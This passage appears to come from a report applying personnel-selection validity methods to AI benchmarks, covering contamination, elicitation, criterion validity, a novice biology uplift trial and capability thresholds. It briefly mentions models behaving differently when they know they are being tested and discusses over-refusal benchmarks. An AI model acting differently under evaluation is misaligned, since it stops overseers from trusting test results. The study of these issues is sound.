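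The method can also reveal a misnamed benchmark. In one question from BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

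By contrast, benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, passed the test because they correlated with each other far more than with any capability. They also had a strong negative correlation with benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. Desai and colleagues treat this as a sign that the two concepts are distinct, though both sets of benchmarks could be measuring a single readiness to refuse, scored in opposite directions.

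The findings about capabilities are limited because builders did not plan the benchmarks as a set, so most capabilities do not appear in every format, and because Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor. Epoch AI found a modest advantage for benchmarks in the same category, so subject may matter slightly more than these results suggest. The pattern was the same for models released before and after October 2024, but every task involved a single question and answer, and agents that work for hours might show a different pattern.

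The failure is also the reverse of the one in assessment centers, where two ratings of the same competency barely agree. AI models' scores on nearly all benchmarks correlate with each other, so a developer who reports that a new reasoning benchmark correlates at .80 with an established one has shown very little. The new benchmark might correlate at .80 with a history quiz too. It would be more informative to compare it with a benchmark expected to correlate weakly with it.

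### What benchmark builders check

Few builders make that comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers justify their benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining articles and kept 445. For each of these, one expert answered a set of questions.

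| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Takes at least some questions from whatever data was easy to get | 39% |
| Compares results with a benchmark of something similar | 35% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were for disputed concepts, such as "harmlessness". The 53 percent figure is generous because it includes builders who only argued that their tasks were realistic. The counts are approximate because two experts reviewed the same 46 articles and their average agreement (kappa) was only .52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it provides little evidence about the tests used in most decisions to release a model.

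Convenient questions can distort a score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model that does well on AIME may still fail when the numbers are large, although a teacher could reasonably assume that a student who solved these problems would need only a calculator to handle larger numbers.

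Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its builders described as a test of informal reasoning. Solving one takes reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. The builders gave their own model a calculator, but other testers might not, and scores would then differ for reasons other than reasoning ability. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics but are more doubtful about what it shows about logical reasoning.

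### Answers in the training data

The questions and answers of a public benchmark like GSM8K may be in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Employers face a similar problem only when someone leaks a test. When researchers wrote new problems like those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them, so memorization had probably raised their GSM8K scores.

Contamination can happen even if developers try to avoid it. A model may have seen only part of an answer, or a closely related problem. Developers also tend to keep training methods that raise scores on well-known benchmarks. Over the years, this fits models to those benchmarks even if no model ever sees their questions.

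The usual way to check whether a model has memorized published questions is to test it on new ones of the same kind. If it gets 92 percent on the published questions and 90 percent on the new ones, memorization probably doesn't explain its score. If it drops to 70 percent, either it had seen the published questions or the new ones are harder. Giving both sets to people who have seen neither would help distinguish these explanations. An easier check is to alter the published questions in ways that should not affect the score. Kearns cites studies in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically.

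Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders keep some questions private and generate others by a procedure that can always produce more. They also suggest that the published file include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find the file in their training data and remove it.

Contamination can make a poor benchmark appear to have convergent validity. Suppose two reasoning benchmarks have both been online for years. Models that memorized one will often have memorized the other, so scores on the two will correlate, and a researcher may conclude that both measure reasoning. An evaluator should therefore compare a public benchmark with a private one where possible.

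### Sensitivity to format

A person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can tick a box, write the name or say it aloud. Models are less reliable at giving the same answer in different formats. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a structured format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data, and a model can give the right answer and still lose the mark for a misplaced bracket. Complicated instructions lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, so they exaggerate the differences between models.

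Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large study. The average correlation was .74 on ten benchmarks but only .25 on four others, which counted a free-form answer as correct only if it matched a label exactly. HELM had included a few worked examples in each prompt and Desai and colleagues had not. This probably explains the difference, since the examples show a model what form the answer should take. The figures are rough, because the two studies had only three models in common, and a rank correlation between three models can take only a few values. Desai and colleagues still thought the problem serious enough to leave the four benchmarks out.

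Evaluators can measure the effect of format by giving a model the same 200 questions as multiple choice and then, in a new session, as free text. If the free-text answers are scored correctly, any consistent difference in scores is due to the format. Bean and colleagues also suggest testing whether a model can produce the required format, and letting it try again when only the format was wrong.

### How hard the testers tried

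Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and the result depends partly on the tester. Giving the model worked examples, a calculator or more attempts can raise its score without changing the model itself.

The effect of the number of attempts is the easiest of these to calculate. If a model solves a task on 10 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 65 percent in ten attempts (1 − .9¹⁰) and 88 percent in twenty. Two teams could therefore report 10 percent and 88 percent for the same model and task, and both would be right. Bean and colleagues mention such a case from the dangerous-capability tests of Phuong's team at Google DeepMind. The model could do the tasks but would rarely succeed, because the best results came from answers it was unlikely to give.

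The relevant figure depends on whether the user can recognize a success. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once when an attempt has worked, so the 88 percent figure fairly describes what the model offers them. The 10 percent figure is a better description for someone who asks for legal advice and cannot tell good from bad.

Differences in elicitation can also distort comparisons between capabilities. If a developer spends three months on tools for its coding tests and an afternoon on its biology tests, the model may look much better at coding than at biology, partly because of the difference in effort. Evaluators should report the prompts, tools, attempts and time they used for each test, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Even a careful test may mislead, since a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

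### Planning a crossed test

Evaluators who design new tests can avoid the main weakness of the Desai study by planning capabilities and methods together. Take the two cyber capabilities that separated model A from model B, finding unknown flaws and moving through a network. An evaluator could write a multiple-choice exam and a practical exercise for each, and give all four to the same models:

| | Written exam | Practical exercise |
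|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Choose the line of code with the flaw | Find a flaw in a working program |
| Moving through a network | Choose the next step from a description | Reach a target computer in a simulated network |

If the two tests of finding flaws give similar rankings of models and the two practical exercises do not, the evaluator has good reason to report the capabilities separately. If the two practical exercises give the most similar rankings, they may be measuring something both require, such as persistence in long tasks or skill with a command line. An exam would then be a poor substitute for a practical exercise, even on the same subject.

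The evaluator also has to decide how large a difference is enough. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave models two personality questionnaires covering the same five traits, and required scores for the same trait to correlate more strongly than scores for different traits by an average of more than .40. Few capability tests could meet that standard at present. If scores for different capabilities correlate at .70, the gap cannot exceed .30 even when the two tests of each capability agree perfectly. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the general factor first and examining the correlations that remain. Comparing models of similar size and age would do much the same thing, but would leave fewer models to compare.

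A benchmark that doesn't measure the capability it is named after can still be useful under a narrower name. GSM8K can support the claim that a model "solves grade-school word problems," and a school choosing a homework assistant may need nothing more. Calling the same score "reasoning" could lead a hospital or a bank to rely on it too, but they would need evidence from other tests first.

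## Checking that a score predicts results outside the test

A hospital choosing an AI system may not care whether a benchmark measures "reasoning", as long as the systems that score well on it make fewer mistakes with patients. A benchmark whose scores predict outside results in this way has criterion validity. McClelland's question about piano playing would have it too, but only until applicants heard about the question. Work psychologists have much more evidence on criterion validity than AI evaluators do, collected over about a century, and they still disagree about some of the basic figures.

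### Comparing test scores with job performance

The cleanest way to validate a hiring test is to give it to applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and see a year later whether the high scorers do better work. Psychologists call this a predictive study. Most employers don't want to ignore the scores when hiring, so they often run a concurrent study instead, in which they test current workers and compare the scores with supervisors' ratings.

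The result is a correlation, and even a respectable one allows many wrong predictions. If scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at .31, someone in the top half on the test has about a 60 percent chance of being in the top half on the job, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. At .51, the chance is 67 percent.

Some of those mistakes may be the supervisor's. When two supervisors rate the same worker, their ratings of overall performance correlate at only .52 on average, according to *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996). About three quarters of the people behind that figure came from one large study. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples with a method that stops large studies from dominating, and found .65. Supervisors agreed more about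 ordinary workers (.68) than about managers (.57), and the paper advises against using a single figure for all jobs.

The choice of figure matters because psychologists use it to estimate how well a test would predict performance if the ratings contained no error:

corrected validity = observed validity / √(reliability of the ratings)

Correction raises an observed correlation of .25 to .35 if the reliability of supervisors' ratings is .52, but only to .31 if it is .65. So the less supervisors agree with each other, the better the test looks after correction. This is reasonable if their disagreements are random errors, but less so if one supervisor sees a nurse with patients and the other sees her paperwork, since both may be right. The formula also can't remove errors that supervisors share, such as rating cheerful people too highly.

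Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, go further and argue that only about a quarter of the variation in ratings reflects differences between workers. They would therefore square the observed correlation and multiply the result by four. A test with an observed correlation of .25 would then account for 25 percent of the variation that reflects those differences, rather than 6 percent. This is the same as using the formula above with a reliability of .25. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* disputes the proposal and defends the usual coefficients.

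### Correcting for people who were never hired

A second correction, for range restriction, is more disputed. A test can look weak among current employees because the employer has already turned away the low scorers. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most points, mainly because short people seldom become professionals. Supporters of aptitude tests cited range restriction in their defense against Thorndike and Hagen's results. To correct for it, a researcher needs to know how much wider the spread of scores was among applicants than among employees, and most studies don't report that.

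Earlier reviewers estimated the spread from the few studies that reported it and corrected all the others by the same amount. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that this was a mistake. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among those hired is 60 percent of the spread among all applicants, and the correction can raise the validity by two thirds. But in a concurrent study, the employer usually hired people in some other way, such as by interview. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between two different methods was .50. Even if interview and test scores correlate that strongly, the spread shrinks by no more than about 10 percent unless the employer hired fewer than one applicant in ten.

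The best-known correlation between cognitive ability and job performance, .51, came from 515 studies of a test battery that the US Employment Service used. The average observed correlation in jobs of medium complexity was .28. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised it to .36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the range restriction correction would be right only if employers had been hiring by some method that correlated at .80 or more with the test. They dropped that correction, added later studies and arrived at .31.

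They did the same for other methods. The older figures in this table are from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter that psychologists had relied on since.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (the same planned questions for everyone) | .51 | .42 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by which answers predicted performance | .35 | .38 |
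| Work sample | .54 | .33 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 |
| Assessment center | .37 | .29 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |

Some of the changes have causes other than range restriction. The work sample figure fell because a newer review of 54 studies replaced one from 1974. The lower figure fits poorly with McClelland's expectation that work samples would do much better than intelligence tests. The figure for integrity tests is the average of .44 and .18, which come from two careful reviews that nobody has reconciled.

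Critics think Sackett and colleagues now correct too little for range restriction. The manual for the Employment Service's battery lists the spread of scores in each sample, and Hunter had found it much narrower than the spread among workers in general. Sackett and colleagues object that workers in general are not the applicants for one job. The critics reply that applicants' scores vary only about 10 percent less than those of workers in general. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett's group says it does favor correcting when the information exists, but considers severe restriction uncommon.

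The estimate for cognitive ability has fallen again with newer data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 40,740 people in 153 samples from this century and finds an observed correlation of .16, or .22 after correction. The critics still object, and several of them wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

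Researchers dispute the observed correlations much less than the corrected ones, and the .23 that McClelland set aside in 1973 is well within the observed range. Whether the true figure is .22 or .51 depends largely on assumptions about people who were never hired. An AI evaluator who reports that a benchmark predicts an outcome should therefore give the raw correlation first and each correction separately.

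### Whether experts choose the right traits

These studies start from a finished test. A job analyst also needs to know whether the experts chose the right attributes to test, and psychologists had long largely assumed that they did. Weekley, Labrador and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity*, using 48 validation studies from 25 organizations.

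In these studies, 1,533 job holders and supervisors rated how important personality traits were for a job, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another 12,210 employees filled in a personality questionnaire with ten items per trait, such as "I am always coming up with new ideas" for innovation. Their supervisors rated their performance, and these ratings were almost always collected only for research. Weekley and colleagues could then compare how important the experts thought each trait was with how well it predicted performance. If experts know what a job takes, the traits they rate as more important should predict performance better.

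Weekley and colleagues sorted the jobs into four families and averaged the results within each. They found a strong relationship in three of the four. The last column of the table gives the correlation when the one trait named there is left out, calculated from their published averages.

| Job family | Studies | Traits | Correlation of importance with validity | Without one trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
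| Customer service representatives | 10 | 16 | .56 | .16 (persuasion) |
| Retail managers | 15 | 21 | .50 | .30 (independence) |
| Retail associates | 12 | 20 | .49 | .32 (independence) |
| Sales professionals | 11 | 18 | −.02 | .09 (independence) |

The three strong results each depend heavily on one trait. Experts rated independence lowest of all for both kinds of retail job, and its correlation with performance there was in fact slightly negative. They ranked the other traits less accurately. For retail managers, they gave self-control (4.46) and initiative (4.49) almost the same rating, but self-control correlated with performance at .08 and initiative at .29. The experts may be better at identifying an attribute the job doesn't need than at judging which of the rest matters most. That would still be useful, since a linkage table is largely used to rule out attributes.

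The sample size here is the number of traits, not the thousands of employees. With 20 traits, an observed correlation of .50 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .07 to .77. By the same calculation, the sales result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. Weekley and colleagues suspect that the sales job family was too mixed. Its jobs involved transactions from $100 to $100,000, and some people looked after existing clients while others looked for new ones. When there are two ways to succeed at a job, a trait's average importance may not be accurate for either.

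On the other hand, the true relationship could be stronger than the table suggests, because two features of the data tend to weaken a correlation. The experts considered nearly everything important (the average rating was 4.22 out of 5), and some of the studies never tested the traits with the lowest ratings.

Supervisors' importance ratings predicted validity better than job holders' did, averaging .43 against .29. Weekley and colleagues conclude that supervisors may be more accurate. But supervisors also supplied the performance ratings, which could also explain the difference. If shop supervisors believe that initiative matters, they may give higher ratings to people who show it, whether or not those people sell more. Sales records or customer complaints would be a safer measure of performance.

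Experts who said they knew the job extremely well did better than the others (.40 against .22), but long experience in the job or the industry made no reliable difference. Removing extreme ratings didn't help either. The experts' ratings were very reliable, averaging .89, and presumably this was true in the sales jobs too, so a panel can agree closely on a list that predicts nothing.

Earlier attempts to show that experts can tell which measures predict performance had mostly failed. As Weekley and colleagues recount, Cheri Ostroff and Neal Schmitt found in 1987 that the dimensions of an in-basket exercise that experts thought essential predicted performance no better than the others. In 1990 a study of interview questions found the expected relationship in one of three samples and slightly negative ones in the other two. But Weekley and colleagues calculated correlations of about .4 from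 the ratings and validities published in two later personality studies. All this support concerns personality, so it doesn't show whether experts are equally good at judging which mental abilities a job requires.

Like factor analysis, the method can't detect the value of an ability that every worker has. Weekley and colleagues mention accounting firms where experts called numerical reasoning important but doubted that it separated good accountants from poor ones, because everyone the firms hired was good at it. AI systems may differ in such abilities, so a validation study on them could detect that the abilities matter.

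### Why almost any set of tests will predict

Murphy (2009), in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things, but Validity Isn't One of Them*, explains that when all the tests correlate with one another, almost any selection of them will predict about as well as the right selection. Suppose an evaluator believes that customer support takes planning, memory and tact, picks a benchmark for each, and finds that the total predicts how many complaints a model resolves. That result doesn't show that the three categories were well chosen.

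The arithmetic is simple. Take six tests with equal spreads, where every pair correlates at r. Add up the scores on three of them, then on the other three. The correlation between the two totals is:

3r / (1 + 2r)

| Correlation between single tests | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| .10 | .25 |
| .30 | .56 |
| .70 | .88 |

At a correlation of .70, an employer who picked the wrong three tests would rank the applicants in nearly the same order as one who picked the right three, and would hire mostly the same people. Military data fit this, since test combinations that the US armed forces designed for particular jobs have usually predicted performance in those jobs no better than general combinations. At .10 the choice matters a good deal, and Murphy has accepted that matching tests to jobs may help with personality traits, which often correlate weakly. So Weekley's results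 and Murphy's argument are compatible.

Murphy concludes more broadly that comparing a test's content with a job's has little if any bearing on prediction, though it helps make tests acceptable to applicants and defensible in court. One of the reviews Sackett and colleagues used suggests this is too strong. In that review, job-specific knowledge tests correlated with performance at .31, compared with an average of .22 for all knowledge tests, including those unrelated to the job.

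A test can even predict performance better when its scoring ignores what the answers mean. Biographical questionnaires ask about things like past jobs and hobbies. Their corrected validity is .40 when researchers score the answers by how they correlated with good performance in earlier samples, and .22 when researchers score them by a theory of what the job requires. The gap remains when both methods are applied to the same questions. McClelland's piano question is an example of the first method.

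AI benchmarks are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average correlation between tests was .73. At that level, the totals of two separate sets of three tests would correlate at .89. So an evaluator's benchmarks for planning, memory and tact might predict results hardly better than benchmarks for geometry, chemistry and French history. A fairer trial would compare the chosen benchmarks with many random sets of three, and with a plain average of all the benchmarks. If the chosen ones predict clearly better, that is some evidence for the categories. Zhu's comparison suggests that the margin may be small, since three factors predicted the work benchmarks only slightly better than an average did.

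None of this matters much to an employer who only wants to rank models, unless unusual training has made one of them an exception to the general pattern. The employer could spot such an exception in advance only with the right categories.

### Novices in a laboratory

Whether a written test predicts results outside the test matters most in biology. By 2025 language models were outscoring experts on written tests of virology and laboratory troubleshooting, and several developers cited the risk that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. But nobody had run a large public trial testing whether amateurs get further in the laboratory with a model than without one.

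In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomized trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The others had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included useless ones.

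Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus participants made was a harmless one that laboratories use routinely. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Staff graded the samples without knowing which group each came from.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
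|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Kept cells alive through three rounds of growth | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters for the central tasks | 12% | 27% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The gap in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance, although people with models succeeded there about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The exception was finishing the DNA task, where the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Pooling all tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

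The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely for these people and models, but it can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none. So few people finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between results on written tests and in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Much laboratory skill is also easier to show than to describe, and participants both with and without the models named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, belief that the models were useful fell among people who had them and rose among people who didn't. The participants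 may also have used the models badly, since 40 percent never uploaded a picture of their work, but heavier users did no better in cell culture.

The trial did not prove the written tests invalid. Hong and colleagues picked models that scored well on those tests, so the trial has one high score and one small effect, and a validity coefficient needs variation in scores. If a third group had used a much weaker model and done worse than the second group, the written tests would have had some criterion validity, even though the benefit was smaller than people had feared.

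The models are also old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate because later systems make fewer errors and people are learning to use them better. The forecasts may be the more lasting result. The experts and forecasters wrongly expected models to more than double the completion rate, and a threat model built on their judgment would have contained the same error.

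### Benchmarks and paid work

For ordinary work, evaluators can use outcomes closer to those employers care about. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. At the time, the leading model on GDPval won or tied nearly half its comparisons with professionals.

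Both figures are too old to describe current systems, but the contrast between them is still useful. The freelance projects were often longer, and many required video or three-dimensional models, where one corrupt file can ruin the whole job. A company that took the GDPval figure to mean that AI "can do about half of professional work" would have badly overestimated its ability to do animation.

METR found a similar gap in 2025, when it let 16 experienced programmers use AI tools on a random half of their own tasks. The tools were built on models that did well on coding benchmarks. The programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use the tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. This result, too, comes from early 2025 and from people who knew their software extremely well.

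Such studies show that a benchmark score can't be read as a success rate at work, but they don't show that benchmarks rank models wrongly. A benchmark could rank twenty models correctly and still overstate each one's success rate by forty points, just as a consistent but overly generous rater can rank employees correctly while scoring them all too high.

To check the ranking, a software company could randomly assign its bug reports to fifteen models and record whether maintainers accepted each fix and whether it still worked a month later. It could then correlate each model's success rate with its benchmark scores. The company should hide which model wrote each fix, because maintainers may review a fix less carefully if they know it came from the top-ranked model. Two maintainers should judge some of the same fixes so that the company can measure how reliable their judgments are.

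The choice of models would affect the result as much as the choice of applicants does in hiring. If all fifteen are among this month's best, their scores will be close together and even a good benchmark may look useless, whereas nearly any benchmark will look good if half of them are three years old. The company should probably include both old and new models and report the correlation among the newest ones separately, since those are the ones it might buy.

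### Harms that nobody may stage

This kind of validation isn't possible for pandemic risk, because no one can give a model to would-be attackers and count the outbreaks that follow. A dangerous-capability test therefore has to be validated against something else.

Hong's trial used a stand-in, a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Cyber evaluators do the same when they let a model attack a simulated network. A good stand-in gives an objective outcome, unlike a supervisor's rating, but evaluators must separately argue that it resembles the harm. That argument relies on expert judgment, much as a linkage in job analysis does.

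A written test that predicts success at the stand-in may not predict success at the real thing, even if success at the stand-in does. Suppose the written test correlates at .50 with success at the stand-in, which would correlate at .50 with success at the real thing. The correlation between the written test and success at the real thing could then be anywhere from −.50 to 1, so without further assumptions, the evaluator hasn't even shown that it is positive. Making the stand-in closer to the harm narrows that range, but also makes the trial more dangerous to run and to publish.

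If novices fail at a task that is easier than the real harm, even with the materials laid out for them, they are unlikely to manage the harm itself. Hong's trial was easier than a real attack in only some ways. Participants had a stocked laboratory and a simplified DNA task, and they never had to join the steps into one project. But they had to stop after eight weeks and could not study at home or ask a friend, limits that a determined attacker would not have.

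When only nine of 153 people finish, progress through 22 intermediate steps gives much more information than the final outcome. But the steps where a model helps may not be the ones that hold attackers back. People with models started more tasks and got further into them than people without them, but finished the DNA task less often.

Records of real harm are the remaining source of evidence. Fraud and computer intrusions are common, and investigators can sometimes tell what part a model played. But developers add safeguards to the models that score highest on dangerous-capability tests, or don't release them. Nobody learns what attackers would have done with an unreleased model, just as an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The records will mostly cover models that scored low or had strong safeguards, so a test could appear to predict nothing because developers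 had acted on its results. This is direct range restriction, which Sackett and colleagues agree can be severe. Psychologists can at least look up how widely the rejected applicants' scores varied. With AI models, the missing cases are the ones the test was designed to assess, and they may not resemble the rest.

Forecasts can fill some of the gap if somebody checks them against results. Before each stand-in trial, the experts who judge a developer's threat models could write down what they expect, as the forecasters did for Hong's trial. After several trials, a committee could see which experts tend to overestimate or underestimate the results, and by how much. Their estimates of the harm itself would still be untested, but the committee would have some reason to trust one expert's number over another's.

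## Setting levels and thresholds, and combining scores

Even when a test predicts job performance well, an employer using it to hire has to choose a passing score. If a test for software maintainers has 50 questions, someone has to decide whether 29 right answers are enough. Similarly, an AI developer whose models keep improving at biology has to choose the level of ability at which to add safeguards.

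### Anchors, importance and level

Behavioral anchors are examples attached to points along a scale, like Fleishman's highway signs and apartment leases. In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall described a careful way to write them, which they had tried with nurses. One group of nurses wrote examples of good and bad behavior under headings such as a particular skill. A second group sorted the examples without being told which headings they had been written for, and examples that ended up under different headings were no use as anchors. Builders of an AI rubric could do the same. If experts can't tell whether an example belongs under "planning" or "working memory", it won't help anyone rate either.

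O*NET rates importance and level separately because an ability can be essential to a job even at a modest level, as reading is for a bus driver who must read road signs. The National Research Council's 2010 review of O*NET and a 2016 article by the sociologist Michael Handel both criticized the level scales. The anchor near the top of the written comprehension scale is reading a repair manual for a missile guidance system, and few raters know how hard that is. The scale also has no unit, so the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 5 to 6. Importance and level ratings tend to rise together across occupations, so it is doubtful that raters always distinguish them.

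Collecting ratings of only importance or only required level is still risky. Prunty and colleagues asked workers how important each capability was for an activity, but not how much of it the activity required. They considered it impractical to have employees rate the demands of every piece of work. Their suitability score therefore can't show whether a system is good enough for an activity. Suppose a worker gives planning 40 out of 100 points for arranging a meeting and also for arranging a factory move. If the other points are the same too, a system gets the same score for both activities, even if it can only manage the meeting.

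### Setting a cut score

In the Angoff method, experts imagine a person who is only just qualified and estimate the probability that this person would get each question right. The sum of an expert's probabilities is the score that expert expects this person to get, and the average of these scores across experts is the cut score.

Suppose the maintainers' test has five groups of ten questions, and the questions within a group are equally hard, so each rater gives one probability per group. The numbers are invented.

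| Ten questions on | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a short function returns | .9 | .9 | .9 |
| Where a program reads its settings | .8 | .7 | .7 |
| What caused an error message | .6 | .7 | .5 |
| How a value passes through several files | .5 | .4 | .3 |
| Which flaw the existing tests miss | .3 | .3 | .2 |
| **Expected right answers out of 50** | **31** | **30** | **26** |

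The first rater's total is 9 + 8 + 6 + 5 + 3, or 31. The cut score is the average of the three raters' totals (31, 30 and 26), which is 29, so an applicant with 28 right answers fails, although the third rater would have passed her. The average has a standard error of about 1.5 questions, so another panel of three could easily have chosen 27 or 31. Panels often discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did, and rate again. Their estimates usually move closer together, but closer agreement doesn't show that the new cut score is better.

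The Bookmark method needs fewer judgments. The tester orders the questions from easiest to hardest, using the results of people who have already taken the test. Each expert then marks the hardest question that a barely qualified person would probably get right. Dorsey and Oppler compare this with their own proposal, in which experts mark the highest point on an O*NET scale that an AI system could reach. But a bookmark shows what a job requires, while their mark shows what a system can do. An employer needs both to decide whether to use the system.

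Both methods are harder to apply to AI. Examiners can judge how a barely qualified maintainer would do on a test because they have met many of them. Nobody has seen a barely dangerous model, so biologists would have to guess how one would do on a virology exam. The Bookmark method also assumes that anyone who can answer a hard question can probably answer the easier ones. But a model may solve question 45 and fail question 12, in which case ordering the questions by people's results would be a poor guide to what the model can do.

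A tester who expects errors can move the cut score to make the more harmful error less likely. An employer that can easily train new maintainers might accept 27 right answers. For a dangerous capability, the developer should set its threshold for action below the level it fears. Anthropic's first safety policy did this with a sixfold buffer, meant to allow for improvement from further scaling. In October 2024 the company replaced the buffer with a general requirement to estimate the effect of future improvements. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine the right size for a buffer. That seems correct, though a margin is most needed when measurement is poor.

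### What a level means on an AI scale

Some AI scales, including ADeLe's and the one Burnell and colleagues propose, define their levels by comparison with the human population. This gives different capabilities a common unit, but its meaning depends on who is in the sample. The scale is also of little use for abilities that nearly all adults have. If 99 percent of adults can keep track of a hidden object, a system that fails half the time and one that fails nine times in ten will both be near the bottom.

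Other scales describe the performance itself, as the OECD does. A description is easier to check against a system's behavior, but it doesn't determine how far apart the levels are. Prunty and colleagues describe each level and give examples. They also had population shares loosely in mind, from most adults at level 1 to a small minority at level 5, but they do not claim that the levels match fixed shares. In their calculations they assume, without having measured it, that each level is about 2.7 times as difficult as the one below, which makes level 4 about 20 times as difficult as level 1.

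A scale also needs questions at the levels it reports. After Prunty and colleagues merged their capabilities, no question reached level 5 on any dimension, and few reached level 4. Their average estimate of 5.59 for factual memory therefore extrapolates beyond the hardest questions in the test.

Developers' policies mostly define levels by how much a model would help an attacker. This definition is the most relevant to a developer's decision, since the developer cares more about harm than about how the model ranks among humans. But the level then depends on the attacker as well as the model, so the threshold has to specify who the attacker is, what other tools they have, and how much help counts.

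### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a disclosure document, called an S-1, with US regulators. The company's account of its threshold for AI-accelerated research changed within about two weeks, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts:

| Date | Document | Position |
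|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original S-1 | Anthropic might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had happened before, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

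The last two entries are consistent with each other. The system card is about one model, whereas Anthropic based the November 10 determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

The policy allows this. Anthropic can meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, and the system card says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to doing so. The other way to meet the threshold is to "observe or expect" twice the usual rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. In that case, automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

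Anthropic defines "double" as fitting two normal years of gains into one. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would therefore produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold gain. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that.

A trained rater would still have to make several judgments that the policy leaves open:

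- Which measure of overall capabilities to use. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one candidate.
- How fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. Nobody can observe this, and the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest progress over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- How much of the acceleration is "substantially attributable" to automation.
- How confident the company has to be to "expect" a doubling, and how soon it has to come.

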